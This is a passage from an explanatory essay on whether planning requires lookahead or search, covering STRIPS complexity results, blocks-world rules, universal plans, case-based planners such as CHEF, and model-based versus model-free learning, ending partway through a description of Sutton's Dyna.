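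Whether such a planner simulates depends on how it breaks tasks down. When it reaches the task of clearing A, it must determine whether C is still on A. Some planners, such as SHOP, break tasks down in the order the robot will carry them out and update a description of the state after each action, so they simulate. With the methods above, however, SHOP simulates only one course of action. Earlier hierarchical planners such as NOAH kept the subtasks in a partial order and resolved conflicts between them much as the partial-order planner above does, without tracking a current state. Hierarchical planners are therefore mixed evidence against the simulation condition and better evidence against the comparison condition.

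### Whether these planners simulate after all

All of these programs build a structure that becomes a plan once it is complete and consistent, and they usually have to choose among versions of it. The partial-order planner chooses actions and orderings, the satisfiability solver chooses truth values, and the task network planner chooses methods. They reject a version when its parts don't fit together, and they don't compare the outcomes of different courses of action, because every finished plan leads to the goal. If planning requires "simulating future action sequences", and that means stepping from state to state, then the partial-order planner and Satplan don't plan.

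A defender of the view that planning requires lookahead can reply that these programs still represent the effects of actions over time. Satplan's formula has a variable for every fact at every time step. A causal link requires a fact that becomes true at one point in the plan to stay true until a later point. On this view, the programs simulate the future, but in an unusual order.

This is a good reply for Satplan. When its solver succeeds, the assignment it finds describes the whole future under the plan, including how the blocks are arranged at each time. Some forward planners are less explicit. The textbook section *Forward Planning* points out that a forward planner can store just the list of actions that led to a state, and compute what is true there when it needs to. But Satplan has a complete future only for the plan it returns. While it is still choosing a plan, it has fragments of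 many futures, some of them impossible, and the lookahead requirement is that simulation happens at this stage.

The reply is weaker for the partial-order planner. Its causal links cover only the facts the plan depends on, and in the tyre example it finishes without a definite sequence of states. Someone could pick an order for the plan's actions and calculate each state from the action descriptions, but that shows only that the planner has a model from which the results can be derived, which is the prediction condition. If having the model and using it to connect actions is enough for simulation, then simulation adds little to prediction.

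The defender could replace simulation with a broader condition: before acting, the system uses its model to establish that a course of action would reach the goal. All of the planners above meet this condition, and the robot that follows three fixed rules does not. Geffner and Bonet's *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning* defines the field in a similar way, as deriving an agent's behaviour automatically from a model of its actions, sensors and goals. This condition seems better than the lookahead requirement and keeps much of what made that requirement plausible, but it changes what counts as evidence of planning. A researcher might test for planning in a brain or a neural network by looking for future states that appear one after another, in the order in which they would happen. That test would miss a partial-order planner, even while it was producing a correct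 plan.

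## Which planning problems can be solved without search

Partial-order and satisfiability planners don't step through future states, but they still search, because they try out parts of a plan and sometimes have to undo them. The practical claim is that no system can avoid this on hard problems. Whether that is true can be answered partly from complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a type of problem grows with the problem's size, and partly from domains where a short rule is enough.

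### How hard planning is in general

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long the computation takes. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, because a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

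Planning is in PSPACE because a program can check whether a plan exists without writing the plan down. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, since a longer plan would visit some state twice and the actions between the two visits could be cut. To check whether N actions or fewer lead from one state to another, the program tries each possible halfway state and runs the same check on each half in turn. Each halving adds one state to remember, and 2ⁿ shrinks to 1 after n halvings, so the program holds only about n states in memory at once. It may still take impractically long to run.

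STRIPS planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE because its actions can simulate a computer. Bylander used one fact for each symbol that each memory cell could hold, more facts for the machine's position and internal state, and three actions for each step of the machine. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when it does. A fast test for whether a plan exists would therefore quickly determine the result of any computation whose memory use is polynomial in the size of its input.

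Bylander then restricted what actions can do:

| Restriction on actions | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions only add facts and never delete them | NP-complete |
| Each action changes one fact, and preconditions only require facts to be true | Polynomial time |
| No preconditions | Polynomial time |

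For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. A polynomial-time method can still involve search. For example, when each action changes one fact, Bylander's method works forward from the start to find which facts it can make true, then backward from the goal to find which facts it can then remove. It repeats this until the two passes agree or it proves that no plan exists.

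These results concern the worst case among problems of unlimited size. They can't show that any particular problem is hard, because for each solvable problem there is a program that prints its plan. A huge search space doesn't prove that a problem is hard either. Russell and Norvig's cargo problem has an enormous search tree but an obvious plan. *Combining Reactivity and Deduction*, a university lecture slide, quotes the AI researcher David Chapman's 1987 "intuition" that planning techniques would not happen to be efficient on practical problems. Forward planners such as FF later did well on many problems that had seemed out of reach, and Bylander himself showed that most problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they are distributed.

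The results also apply to every kind of planner, including, as Bylander points out, reactive, hierarchical and case-based ones. If PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as researchers believe, no program, including one that searches, solves every STRIPS problem quickly. Supporting the practical claim requires finding problems where search helps and where a system of reasonable size that doesn't search would fail.

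Some problems are hard only because their plans are long. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take at least 1,048,575 moves. The player can solve the puzzle by moving the smallest disc every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and, on the other turns, making the only legal move with another disc. Writing out the plan takes at least as many steps as it has moves, but choosing each move is easy.

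### A rule for every blocks-world problem

A planner can always solve a blocks-world problem by putting every misplaced block on the table, then building the goal towers from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if its own position, or that of any block beneath it, conflicts with the goal. In the three-block puzzle, all three blocks start out misplaced. A and B are already on the table, so the planner moves only C there, which puts C in its final place. It then moves B onto C and A onto B. Each misplaced block must move at least once, so three moves is the minimum.

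The rule moves each misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once into place, so its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, showed that a program can find a plan within this bound in time that grows no faster than the cube of the problem's size. Slaney and Thiébaux (2001), in *Blocks World Revisited*, describe a way to run the rule in linear time, so doubling the number of blocks about doubles the running time. Their 1995 report is subtitled "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second".

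The plan can be twice as long as necessary. Suppose A is on B, C is by itself, and the goal is to have A on C. The rule moves A to the table and then onto C, when it could move A straight to C. Gupta and Nau's improved rule moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and otherwise puts a misplaced block on the table. It solves this example in one move, but it doesn't always find the shortest plan.

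The remaining difficulty comes from *deadlocks*. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can move into place until the other has moved, so one of them has to go to the table first, and the shortest plan has three moves. With a single deadlock, it doesn't matter which block goes. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one block to the table can resolve several, and a program has to find the smallest set of blocks that resolves them all. Gupta and Nau proved that this makes finding the shortest plan NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Before the proof, they asked several planning researchers about the version where the goal fixes every block's position. Some thought shortest plans were obviously easy to find, and others thought they obviously weren't.

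Even the shortest plan can often be found. Slaney and Thiébaux's program finds shortest plans for problems with up to about 150 blocks. They found that the hardest problems with 100 blocks have around 14 towers. Problems with many small towers have few deadlocks, and in problems with a few tall towers the deadlocks are small. Finding any plan in this domain takes no search, but finding the shortest one requires choosing among combinations of blocks.

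### Perfect and nearly perfect heuristics

A *perfect heuristic* gives the exact number of moves from each state to the goal. A program that has one doesn't need to explore. If the goal is k moves away, some move leads to a state k − 1 moves away, and the program takes it. At the start of the three-block puzzle, the distance is three. Moving C to the table reduces it to two, moving C onto B leaves it at three, and moving B onto C raises it to four. The program moves C to the table and continues this way, never returning to an option it rejected. It still has to derive the results of possible moves one step ahead, so it meets the prediction condition, but its search only follows a shortest path.

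Someone who can compute exact distances to the goal quickly can also find shortest plans quickly. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is PSPACE-complete too, so a perfect heuristic is hard to compute in general, though it can be easy to compute in particular domains.

A program that has to guarantee the shortest plan can need a lot of search even if its heuristic, which estimates the number of moves remaining, is nearly perfect. Suppose 20 blocks each have to move onto a different base block, in any order, with one move each. The shortest plan has 20 moves, and after making any subset of them the program is still on a shortest path, which gives 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Suppose also that the heuristic is exactly one too low for every state except the goal. A*, the standard algorithm for shortest plans, extends the state with the lowest total of moves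 made and estimated moves remaining. That total is 20 for the goal and 19 for the other states on these paths, so A* has to go through all million or so states before it can stop. Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger proved in 2008 that the number of states A* has to extend also grows exponentially in several standard planning domains, including some where a program written for the domain finds shortest plans quickly.

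If any plan will do, a much worse heuristic can be enough. One such heuristic for the blocks world gives each misplaced block two points if it is on another block and one point if it is on the table. The three-block puzzle starts at 4, although the goal is only three moves away. Moving C to the table lowers the score to 2, while moving C onto B leaves it at 4 and moving B onto C raises it to 5. Once C is on the table, moving B onto C lowers the score to 1, and moving A onto B lowers it to 0. In any arrangement short of the goal, the next move of the unstack-and-build rule lowers the score, so a program that always takes a score-lowering move reaches the goal without backtracking. How much search a program needs depends less on the size of the heuristic's errors than on whether the program can reach a state where no move improves the score.

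### Programs that solve a whole domain

*Generalized planning* is the attempt to find a single solution for all the problems in a domain. The unstack-and-build rule is one such solution, and someone had to find it. Recently, researchers have used language models to write solvers for a whole domain.

*Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from using the language model on each problem to using it once, when building the solver. The language model can write parts of a search program, such as a heuristic or the code that lists the states reachable in one action. It can translate a description of the task into a formal model for an existing planner. Or it can write a policy as ordinary code, the only one of the three that may run without search.

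Katz and colleagues trace the policy approach to Silver and others (2024), who asked a model to summarise the domain, describe a strategy in plain language, and then turn the strategy into code. Silver and others ran the code on problems they had held back and returned any errors to the model. The method worked very well in some domains, but in others the strategy was wrong, and correcting the code couldn't fix that. Stein and others (2026) therefore asked for the strategy as pseudocode, an outline of a program, and had the model work through it on test problems before writing the code. This made the resulting programs much more reliable across the domains used in planning competitions.

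Passing the tests doesn't prove that a solver handles every problem in its domain, whereas Gupta and Nau have a proof for the blocks world. Katz and colleagues also expect that pure policy code will be impossible in some domains, and suggest using it for subtasks while a search program handles the rest. They recommend generating and comparing many candidate programs, with the option of returning to earlier ones. That would also be a search, but through programs, and one search could serve every problem in the domain.

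### How large a policy has to be

It is harder to know whether to expect a compact policy in a new domain. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg argued that one usually shouldn't. He considered *universal plans*, which assign an action to every situation an agent could face, so that the agent never has to stop and plan.

Ginsberg argues by counting. Suppose an agent has n on-off sensors, every combination of readings can occur, and the agent only has to decide whether or not to act. There are 2ⁿ situations, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. If the plans are built from two-input logic gates, each gate can be one of 16 types, and each of its inputs comes from a sensor or another gate, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits with g gates. If there are far fewer circuits than plans, almost no plan has a circuit of that size. With 20 sensors, the bound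 on circuits doesn't reach the number of plans until there are about 31,000 gates, and with 40 sensors it takes about 15 billion. Ginsberg's estimate, on the order of 2ⁿ gates, is a little too high, but the number does nearly double with each extra sensor.

The count includes every universal plan, and most of them assign actions to situations with no pattern. Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term, replied that real planning problems have structure that a small plan can exploit. Ginsberg's example supports this. Ginsberg said that nine blocks that have to spell "fruitcake" are difficult for a universal plan because they have more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements. But the unstack-and-build rule solves the problem, and Chapman's reply in the same issue of the magazine, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, described a program called Blockhead that solved it efficiently. Ginsberg had objected to an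 earlier solution because it relied on special sensors, such as one that reported how much of the word was complete. His objection has some merit, because finding out whether a block is misplaced means checking everything beneath it, which takes some calculation but no search.

Ginsberg saw that his counting argument might also rule out planning, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He answered that machines could probably copy the way he himself figures out what to do, and that this works because the world is fairly predictable. But if that predictability lets a planner succeed, it could also let a small policy succeed. He concluded, more moderately than his title suggests, that preparing for every possible situation is impractical but preparing for all the reasonably likely ones may not be.

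In 1994 Bart Selman showed that no small universal plan can always produce shortest plans for STRIPS planning problems in general unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is a series of ever more powerful complexity classes above NP, and nearly all complexity theorists believe its levels are distinct.

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved a stronger result, about policies that only have to reach the goal somehow. No policy for STRIPS problems in general can be small, take polynomial time to choose each action, and always reach the goal when it is reachable, again unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The proof turns logic problems into planning problems:

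1. Take formulas over n true-or-false variables. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. This is a standard NP-complete problem.
2. Build one planning domain for all formulas of this size. Some actions choose the value of a variable, which can't change afterwards. Others mark a clause as satisfied if one of its conditions holds. The goal is to have all 8n³ possible clauses marked.
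3. Put the formula into the initial state, by marking in advance every clause that the formula doesn't contain. The goal is then reachable exactly when the formula can be satisfied.
4. Suppose there is a small, fast policy for this domain. Following it for at most 8n³ + 2n actions would show whether the formula can be satisfied, because every action adds a fact and none deletes one. A single small device would then solve every formula with n variables, and Karp and Lipton had proved that if such devices exist for every n, the hierarchy collapses.

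The problems here are hard even though their plans are short and no action deletes a fact. Jonsson and colleagues stress that the result covers any mechanism, including a neural network of limited size and depth.

Without the limit on size, a policy can be an enormous table in which looking up an action is quick. Without the limit on time, it can be a small program that runs a complete planner in each situation and performs the first action of the plan. The planner has to find shortest plans, though. Jonsson and colleagues describe a case with two facts, p and q, where the goal is to make p true and one action would do it. If q is true, a planner that finds longer plans might make q false and then make p true. If q is false, it might make q true and then make p true. An agent that performs only the first action and then plans again will keep changing q forever and never make p true.

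An agent that can undo every action can also reach its goal without looking ahead, by making random moves until it gets there. Jonsson and colleagues proved that, with enough moves, this succeeds with any required probability below 1. In the three-block puzzle, such an agent needs 49 moves on average instead of three. Its program is tiny and chooses each move quickly, but the number of moves can grow with the number of states, which is exponential in the number of facts.

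### What the need for search shows

These theorems are the best support for the practical claim. For broad classes of problems, a system that always succeeds needs either enormous storage or a lot of computation or action after it receives the problem. The theorems don't prove that the computation has to be search, but in practice it is, because every known method for NP-complete problems tries alternatives and abandons some of them in the worst case. The claim fails for the blocks world and other domains where a short rule solves every problem, and for systems that have to handle only the likely situations.

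None of this supports the constitutive claim that planning simply is search. Bylander describes planning as the task of finding a sequence of actions that achieves a goal from a given initial state, and his theorems apply to every method of doing that task, with or without search. If planning meant searching, it would need search by definition, and there would be no question for complexity theory to settle. A method can be needed for a task without being part of its definition, as when most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

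## Planning by adapting old plans

A planner that has already solved a similar problem may be able to avoid most of the search by starting from the old plan. *Case-based planners* retrieve a stored plan, adapt it to the new problem, test the result, repair it if it fails, and store the new plan for later use. Hammond (1986), in *Case-based Planning*, argued that planning is mostly remembering. A surgeon, for instance, recalls earlier operations and changes what has to be different this time, rather than assembling an operation from basic steps.

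### A recipe for beef and broccoli

Hammond's program CHEF invents Szechwan recipes. A user asks for certain ingredients and tastes, and the program has to provide them all in one dish. It started with ten recipes, including beef with green beans and a vanilla soufflé, and with rules about what happens to food when someone chops, marinates or fries it. When a user asked for a stir-fried dish with beef and broccoli, it did the following:

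1. *Anticipation.* CHEF checks requests against the failures it remembers. It had none that involved these ingredients, so it predicted no problem.
2. *Retrieval.* It looked for the recipe that came closest to the request and found beef with green beans, which is a stir-fry, contains beef, and includes a vegetable.
3. *Adaptation.* It replaced the green beans with broccoli. Stored rules about broccoli added a chopping step and adjusted the cooking time. The new recipe fried the beef for one minute, added the broccoli, and fried them together for three more.
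4. *Testing.* CHEF ran the recipe in a simulator, which applies the rules about food to each step. The beef should have been tender and the broccoli crisp, but the broccoli was soggy.
5. *Repair.* Working back through the rules, CHEF found that the beef had released 4.8 teaspoons of liquid, while the broccoli needed a dry pan. It had three general remedies for a side effect that spoils something else cooking at the same time. It could separate the two steps, cook the beef in a way that released no liquid, or add something to get rid of the liquid. It could work out the details only for the first. The repaired recipe fries the broccoli alone, takes it out, fries the beef, and puts the broccoli back for the last half minute.
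6. *Storage.* CHEF stored the recipe under the goals it satisfies and the problem it avoids. Since any meat releases liquid when fried, it also recorded that meat and a crisp vegetable in the same stir-fry are a warning sign.

The next request was for chicken and snow peas, and this time, before looking for a recipe, CHEF predicted that the snow peas would get soggy. It had a recipe for chicken and green beans, whose ingredients were closer to the request, but it chose beef and broccoli because that recipe already dealt with the liquid. It then swapped in the chicken and snow peas. By the end of Hammond's examples, CHEF had made 21 new recipes.

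Hammond mainly criticized earlier planners for repeating their mistakes. They planned for each goal separately, put the pieces together, and then removed the conflicts. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER kept its repaired plans, but according to Hammond it had to build the faulty plan again before it could tell that an old repair applied.

### Other ways to reuse a plan

In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson extended the STRIPS planner to reuse plans. They turned finished plans into *macro-operators*, sequences of actions that the planner can treat as a single action. They also replaced the names of particular objects with variables, so a plan for clearing block A and putting it on block B could work for any two blocks.

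The planner still has to search, but over fewer steps and with more options at each one. Suppose ten actions are possible at every step and the goal is six steps away, which makes a million sequences. If one macro-operator covers three steps and the planner can use it twice, the goal is two steps away, and with 11 options at each step there are only 121 sequences. But if the planner has ten macro-operators and none of them helps, it has 20 options at each of six steps, which makes 64 million sequences. Hammond objects that STRIPS could use a stored plan only when the new goals exactly matched the old ones. This is somewhat unfair, since a macro-operator could also be part of a longer plan. But STRIPS couldn't start from a plan that was nearly right and change it.

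PRIAR, a program that Subbarao Kambhampati and James Hendler described in 1992, records which parts of a plan depend on which others. When it reuses the plan, it pairs the objects in the old problem with those in the new one and checks which dependencies still hold. It removes steps that no longer have a purpose, and a hierarchical planner fills the gaps. Checking the dependencies is quick, and the search happens when PRIAR pairs the objects and when the planner fills the gaps.

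Manuela Veloso's Prodigy/Analogy, developed in the early 1990s, stores the decisions that led to a plan and the reason for each. On a new problem, it goes through those decisions in order. If the reason for a decision still holds, it makes the same choice without exploring the alternatives. If not, an ordinary planner takes over at that point, and most of the search happens there.

One of CHEF's failures shows why it is useful to store the reasons for a plan's steps. Its first strawberry soufflé collapsed because the fruit was too wet, and CHEF repaired the recipe by adding egg white. When it was then asked for a chocolate soufflé, it had only the strawberry recipe to adapt. It replaced the strawberries but kept the extra egg white, so the soufflé was dry. If CHEF had stored the reason for the extra egg white with the recipe, it could have left it out.

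Steve Hanks and Daniel Weld treat adaptation and planning as the same search with different starting points. Their program, SPA, is built on a partial-order planner, whose unfinished plans form a tree with the empty plan at the root. Each branch adds an action or a constraint. SPA starts at the root when it plans from scratch, and at the old plan, further down the tree, when it adapts. From the old plan it can move down by adding actions or constraints, or up by removing them. It can go all the way back to the empty plan, so a badly chosen old plan slows the search but doesn't rule out any solution. SPA also searches before it starts adapting, by trying every way of pairing the old objects with the new ones.

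### Whether adapting is easier than planning

Kambhampati and Hendler had defined the task as changing the old plan as little as possible. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) took this definition literally and analyzed how hard the task is in the worst case. They asked whether, given a plan for one problem, a second problem has a plan that keeps at least k of the old plan's steps. This is at least as hard as planning from scratch, which is the special case where the old plan is empty and k is zero. For STRIPS problems in general it is no harder, since both are PSPACE-complete.

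It can be harder for restricted kinds of problem. Nebel and Koehler found a kind that a planner can solve from scratch in polynomial time, although deciding whether it can keep k old steps is NP-complete. Their proof builds a logic problem into the old plan:

1. Take a formula with m true-or-false variables, made up of clauses that all have to be satisfied. Each variable x has two facts, "x can be true" and "x can be false", and both hold at the start.
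2. The old plan deletes both facts for every variable, which takes 2m steps, and then turns on m + 1 switches.
3. The new goal is to have all the switches on, a value chosen for every variable, and every clause marked as satisfied. Choosing a value or marking a clause requires all the switches to be on and a fact that allows the value in question.
4. Ask for a plan that drops at most m of the old steps. No action can restore a deleted fact, so the planner has to drop at least one of the two deletions for each variable. With m variables, it drops exactly one for each, which leaves every variable with one possible value.
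5. The planner can't avoid this by turning on the switches and marking the clauses before the deletions. No action turns on a switch that is already on, so it would then have to drop all m + 1 of the old switch steps.

Such a plan therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula, and deciding this is a standard NP-complete problem. The planning problem is hard only because the planner has to keep old steps. A planner starting from scratch can leave out the deletions, so every variable can be both true and false, and every clause is easy to satisfy.

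The result still holds if the old and new problems start from the same state and their goals differ by one fact. Adapting a plan also has no worst-case advantage if there is no limit on how much the planner can change. The planner could plan from scratch by starting with an empty plan, adapting it to achieve the first fact in the goal, adapting the result to achieve the first two, and so on. This takes only as many adaptations as the goal has facts, so if each adaptation were fast, planning from scratch would be fast too.

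Nebel and Koehler concluded that keeping as many steps of an old plan as possible makes sense when the plan is already under way and changing it has drawbacks, but not as a way to save computation. They noticed that PRIAR doesn't keep as many steps as possible, although its designers said it did. Like other systems, it uses the old plan as a hint about where to start.

Finding a good plan to adapt can also be hard. Nebel and Koehler proved that finding the pairing of objects that makes an old problem most similar to a new one is NP-hard, even in the blocks world when the goal has several towers. Gupta and Nau's rule solves these blocks-world planning problems quickly, so a program that always searches for the best match could take longer to find an old plan than to make a new one.

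### What adaptation cost in practice

Nebel and Koehler also timed two programs. One was SPA, which had to build a single tower using old plans from tower problems of various sizes. They gave detailed results for a tower of eight blocks. When all the blocks started on the table in both the old and new problems, pairing the blocks and adapting the plan never took longer than planning from scratch. When some blocks started in stacks, the savings were unpredictable, and adaptation could take more than five times as long as planning from scratch. Towers of seven and twelve blocks showed a similar pattern. The time to pair the blocks grew exponentially with their number. Eight blocks can be paired with eight others in 40,320 ways, and no feature of a block indicates which one it corresponds to.

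The other program, MRL, constructs plans as logical proofs. In the blocks world, reusing a plan always took longer than making a new one. Reuse was faster for handling email, where the actions included reading, saving and deleting messages. Planning from scratch took about as long in one domain as in the other, and so did adapting an old plan, so the difference came from pairing objects in the old problem with objects in the new one. In the email domain, a message can only be paired with a message and a mailbox with a mailbox, which leaves few possibilities to check.

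Kambhampati and Hendler had reported that PRIAR saved time in every case they tried, on puzzles much like these, partly because PRIAR was slow at planning from scratch and so had more time to save. Nebel and Koehler acknowledge that their own tests are also limited. They used few kinds of problem and turned off special rules for the blocks world that make SPA much faster. Their results are better evidence of when reuse is worthwhile than of how much time it saves. Reuse helps when the planner is slow, the problems are similar and the objects are easy to pair. Factories are an example of similar problems. Similar parts need similar production plans, and engineers write the plan for a new part by editing the plan for a similar one.

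Case-based planning is therefore still subject to the worst-case theorems. Its value depends on how often new problems resemble old ones, which the theorems don't cover.

### Whether CHEF compares its options

CHEF looks like a counterexample to the comparison condition, because it made the beef and broccoli dish by starting from one recipe, making one substitution and applying the only repair it could work out. When several recipes match a request equally well, it picks one at random.

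CHEF also does little lookahead. Hammond presents the simulator as a replacement for a real kitchen. On that reading, CHEF cooks the dish, finds that it is bad, and learns from the mistake, without simulating anything beforehand. If we instead treat the simulator as part of CHEF's thinking, CHEF does simulate, but it tests one recipe at a time and accepts the first that passes.

The best reply is that adaptation is a small search near a known plan. When the strawberry soufflé collapsed, CHEF found four possible repairs: drain the strawberries, mix in flour, use strawberry preserves, or add egg white. It chose the egg white using rules such as "It is better to add more than to add new". A dish of fish and peanuts needed several rounds of repair. CHEF added salt to bring out the taste of the peanuts, but the salt also brought out a taste of iodine in the fish. It used more rice wine to hide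 the iodine, but the wine made the fish soggy, so it replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger. This is generate and test, which Newell and Simon would certainly call search.

The reply shows that CHEF searches, but not that planning requires lookahead. CHEF chose among the soufflé repairs using rules about which changes usually cause the least trouble, and simulated only the one it had chosen. So it compared the repairs without comparing their outcomes. For the beef and broccoli stir-fry, it didn't compare options at all. If planning required comparison, CHEF would have planned the soufflé but not the stir-fry, even though it used the same method for both and just had fewer repairs that would work for the stir-fry.

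CHEF retrieves a recipe by following an index from one goal to the next, without evaluating each recipe separately. A defender could also argue that this counts as comparing recipes, since CHEF chooses the one that satisfies most of the important goals. But by that standard, looking up a word in a dictionary would mean comparing it with all the others.

### Retrieval and mere recall

If CHEF plans, its retrieval must involve more than remembering. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, describes a two-year-old whose father asks which way to turn at an intersection. The child chooses the way they went the day before, on a trip to the supermarket, and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." This is a good way to choose if the child wants another donut, but the memory gives them no reason to turn that way if they need to get home.

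*Adaptation versus Retrieval Trade-Off Revisited* describes two extremes. A system that can't adapt is like a database that goes through its stored cases until it finds an exact match or runs out. A system with perfect adaptation turns the case it retrieves into a solution without backtracking. Neither searches while adapting, but only the second could solve a problem it hadn't stored. Backtracking therefore can't be what distinguishes planning from recall.

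Hammond isn't consistent about this. He says that a program that only retrieves plans "is not a real planner", but one of his first examples of case-based planning is a person who drives home by recalling the usual route and using it directly. The driver may be closer to a real planner than the program is, because a driver who hears that a bridge is closed will usually take a different route.

Suppose a robot has stored the plan that solved the three-block puzzle: move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Its goal is still A on B on C, but the blocks could now start in any of the 13 arrangements.

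| How the robot uses the stored plan | Arrangements it solves |
|---|---|
| Makes the three moves exactly as stored | 3 |
| Also skips a move if its result is already true | 7 |
| Also clears blocks that are in the way, putting them on the table | 13 |

The first robot only recalls stored plans. The others use information about what each move requires and achieves, which lets the third robot solve every arrangement from one stored plan. The third robot never compares two courses of action. If it works on a description of the blocks, it has a complete plan before it touches anything, but it is closer to the robot with the policy if it makes the same checks on the real blocks as it goes.

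This suggests that retrieval counts as planning when the system uses knowledge of its actions to judge whether the old plan would work now, and changes or rejects it if it wouldn't. The system can do this by checking preconditions or by predicting a failure, as CHEF did with the snow peas. CHEF's prediction came partly from its memory of an earlier dish, but it had built an explanation of why that dish failed, so the prediction also covered ingredients it had never cooked together. The system is still planning even if its judgement is wrong, as it was with the chocolate soufflé.

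This criterion keeps the prediction and use conditions and drops comparison. Researchers can test whether a system meets it by changing a detail that affects whether the old plan works, such as which block is on top, and then one that doesn't, such as the blocks' names. A system that only recalls plans may fail to adjust to the first change or fail because of the second. Kambhampati, who co-designed PRIAR, has more recently argued that language models retrieve plans approximately rather than make them, and the same two changes would fairly test that claim.

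## Lookahead done before the moment of choice

Habits and plans retrieved from memory are products of earlier work. This work doesn't count under the timing condition, which is the only condition that the robot that searched overnight fails. People, animals and programs also look ahead before the moment of choice and keep the results, which might be a single number, a list of likely future situations, a rule, or the settings of a neural network. What they keep determines which changes they can handle later.

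### Habits and models

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish two ways of learning from rewards. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow, but has no information about where the action leads. A *model-based* learner learns which situations and rewards follow from each action and calculates the action's value from them. Calculating a value takes longer than looking up a stored one, but a stored value may be out of date, and calculation also works in situations the learner has never met.

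Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. In some experiments, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill somewhere else. A rat with only a stored value for pressing should press as often as before, but many rats immediately press less, so they must be using information about what the lever produces.

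Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, measured both influences in the same people with a game now known as the *two-step task*. Seventeen people played 201 rounds. In each round, a player first picked option 1 or option 2. Option 1 led to a pink pair of options 70% of the time and to a blue pair 30% of the time, and option 2 had the reverse odds. Players knew that each first option led mostly to one pair, but not which one. The player then picked one option from the pair and either won money or didn't. The chance of winning with each of the four final options drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning.

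The two methods respond differently to rare outcomes. Suppose a player picks option 1, lands on the blue pair, which is unlikely after that choice, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to pick option 1 again, because it ended in a win. A model-based player now values the blue pair more and prefers option 2, which leads there more often. If the best option in each pair was worth 0.5 and the win raises the blue one to 0.6, option 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and option 2 is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

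| Last round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, win | More likely to repeat the first choice | More likely to repeat it |
| Unusual pair, win | More likely to repeat it | Less likely to repeat it |
| Usual pair, no win | Less likely to repeat it | Less likely to repeat it |
| Unusual pair, no win | Less likely to repeat it | More likely to repeat it |

The players used both methods. They tended to repeat choices that had won, but this tendency depended on whether they had reached the usual pair. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. The mixture fitted better than either method alone, though people varied a lot.

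### What the choices can't show

The two-step task shows that people use something like a model, but it doesn't show when they use it. A player who wins on the blue pair could decide immediately that option 2 is now best, store that preference, and act on it in the next round. The choices would look the same if the player instead worked out the best option during the next round.

Brain recordings are more informative about timing. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers have detected rapid sequences of activity that step through states at about 40 to 200 milliseconds each, and have linked them to planning both when people choose and when a reward arrives. A slower process, at about 800 milliseconds per state, is probably closer to the conscious experience of thinking ahead. Nobody knows yet whether the fast and slow processes do different jobs. When a rat pauses at a fork in a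 maze, cells that represent places become active in sequence along the possible paths. Together with the evidence of simulation during rest, these recordings suggest that a definition restricted to the moment of choice would exclude some of what the brain apparently does to prepare its choices.

The choices don't even prove that a player has a model. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that more sophisticated model-free learning can produce behaviour that looks model-based. For example, a learner could treat "I just won on blue" as a separate situation and store a value for each first option in it. After enough rounds it would favour option 2 there, without any information about where option 2 leads.

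Conversely, a model-based player who misunderstands the game can look model-free. Someone who wins after option 1 leads to the blue pair will pick option 1 again if they believe it has started leading there. Players also have little reason to use a model in this game, since model-based planning didn't improve performance on the original task in the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. The 39% is therefore a poor measure of how much people can plan, or of how much they plan when it would help.

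### Planning in the background

Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains and found that a signal in the ventral striatum, which many researchers took to be purely model-free, reflected both kinds of value. One explanation they considered is that a model helps train the habit. The habit would then store a planner's recommendations, and the person could carry them out later without planning again.

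Some artificial agents already learned this way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a design called *Dyna*. A Dyna agent repeats the following steps:

1. It takes an action in the world and observes the next state and the reward.
2. It uses the result to update its policy and its estimates of how good each state is.
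3. It records in its model what the action led to.
4. It picks a state and an action, looks up in the model what would happen, and updates its policy and estimates as if this had really happened. It can do this many times for each real action.

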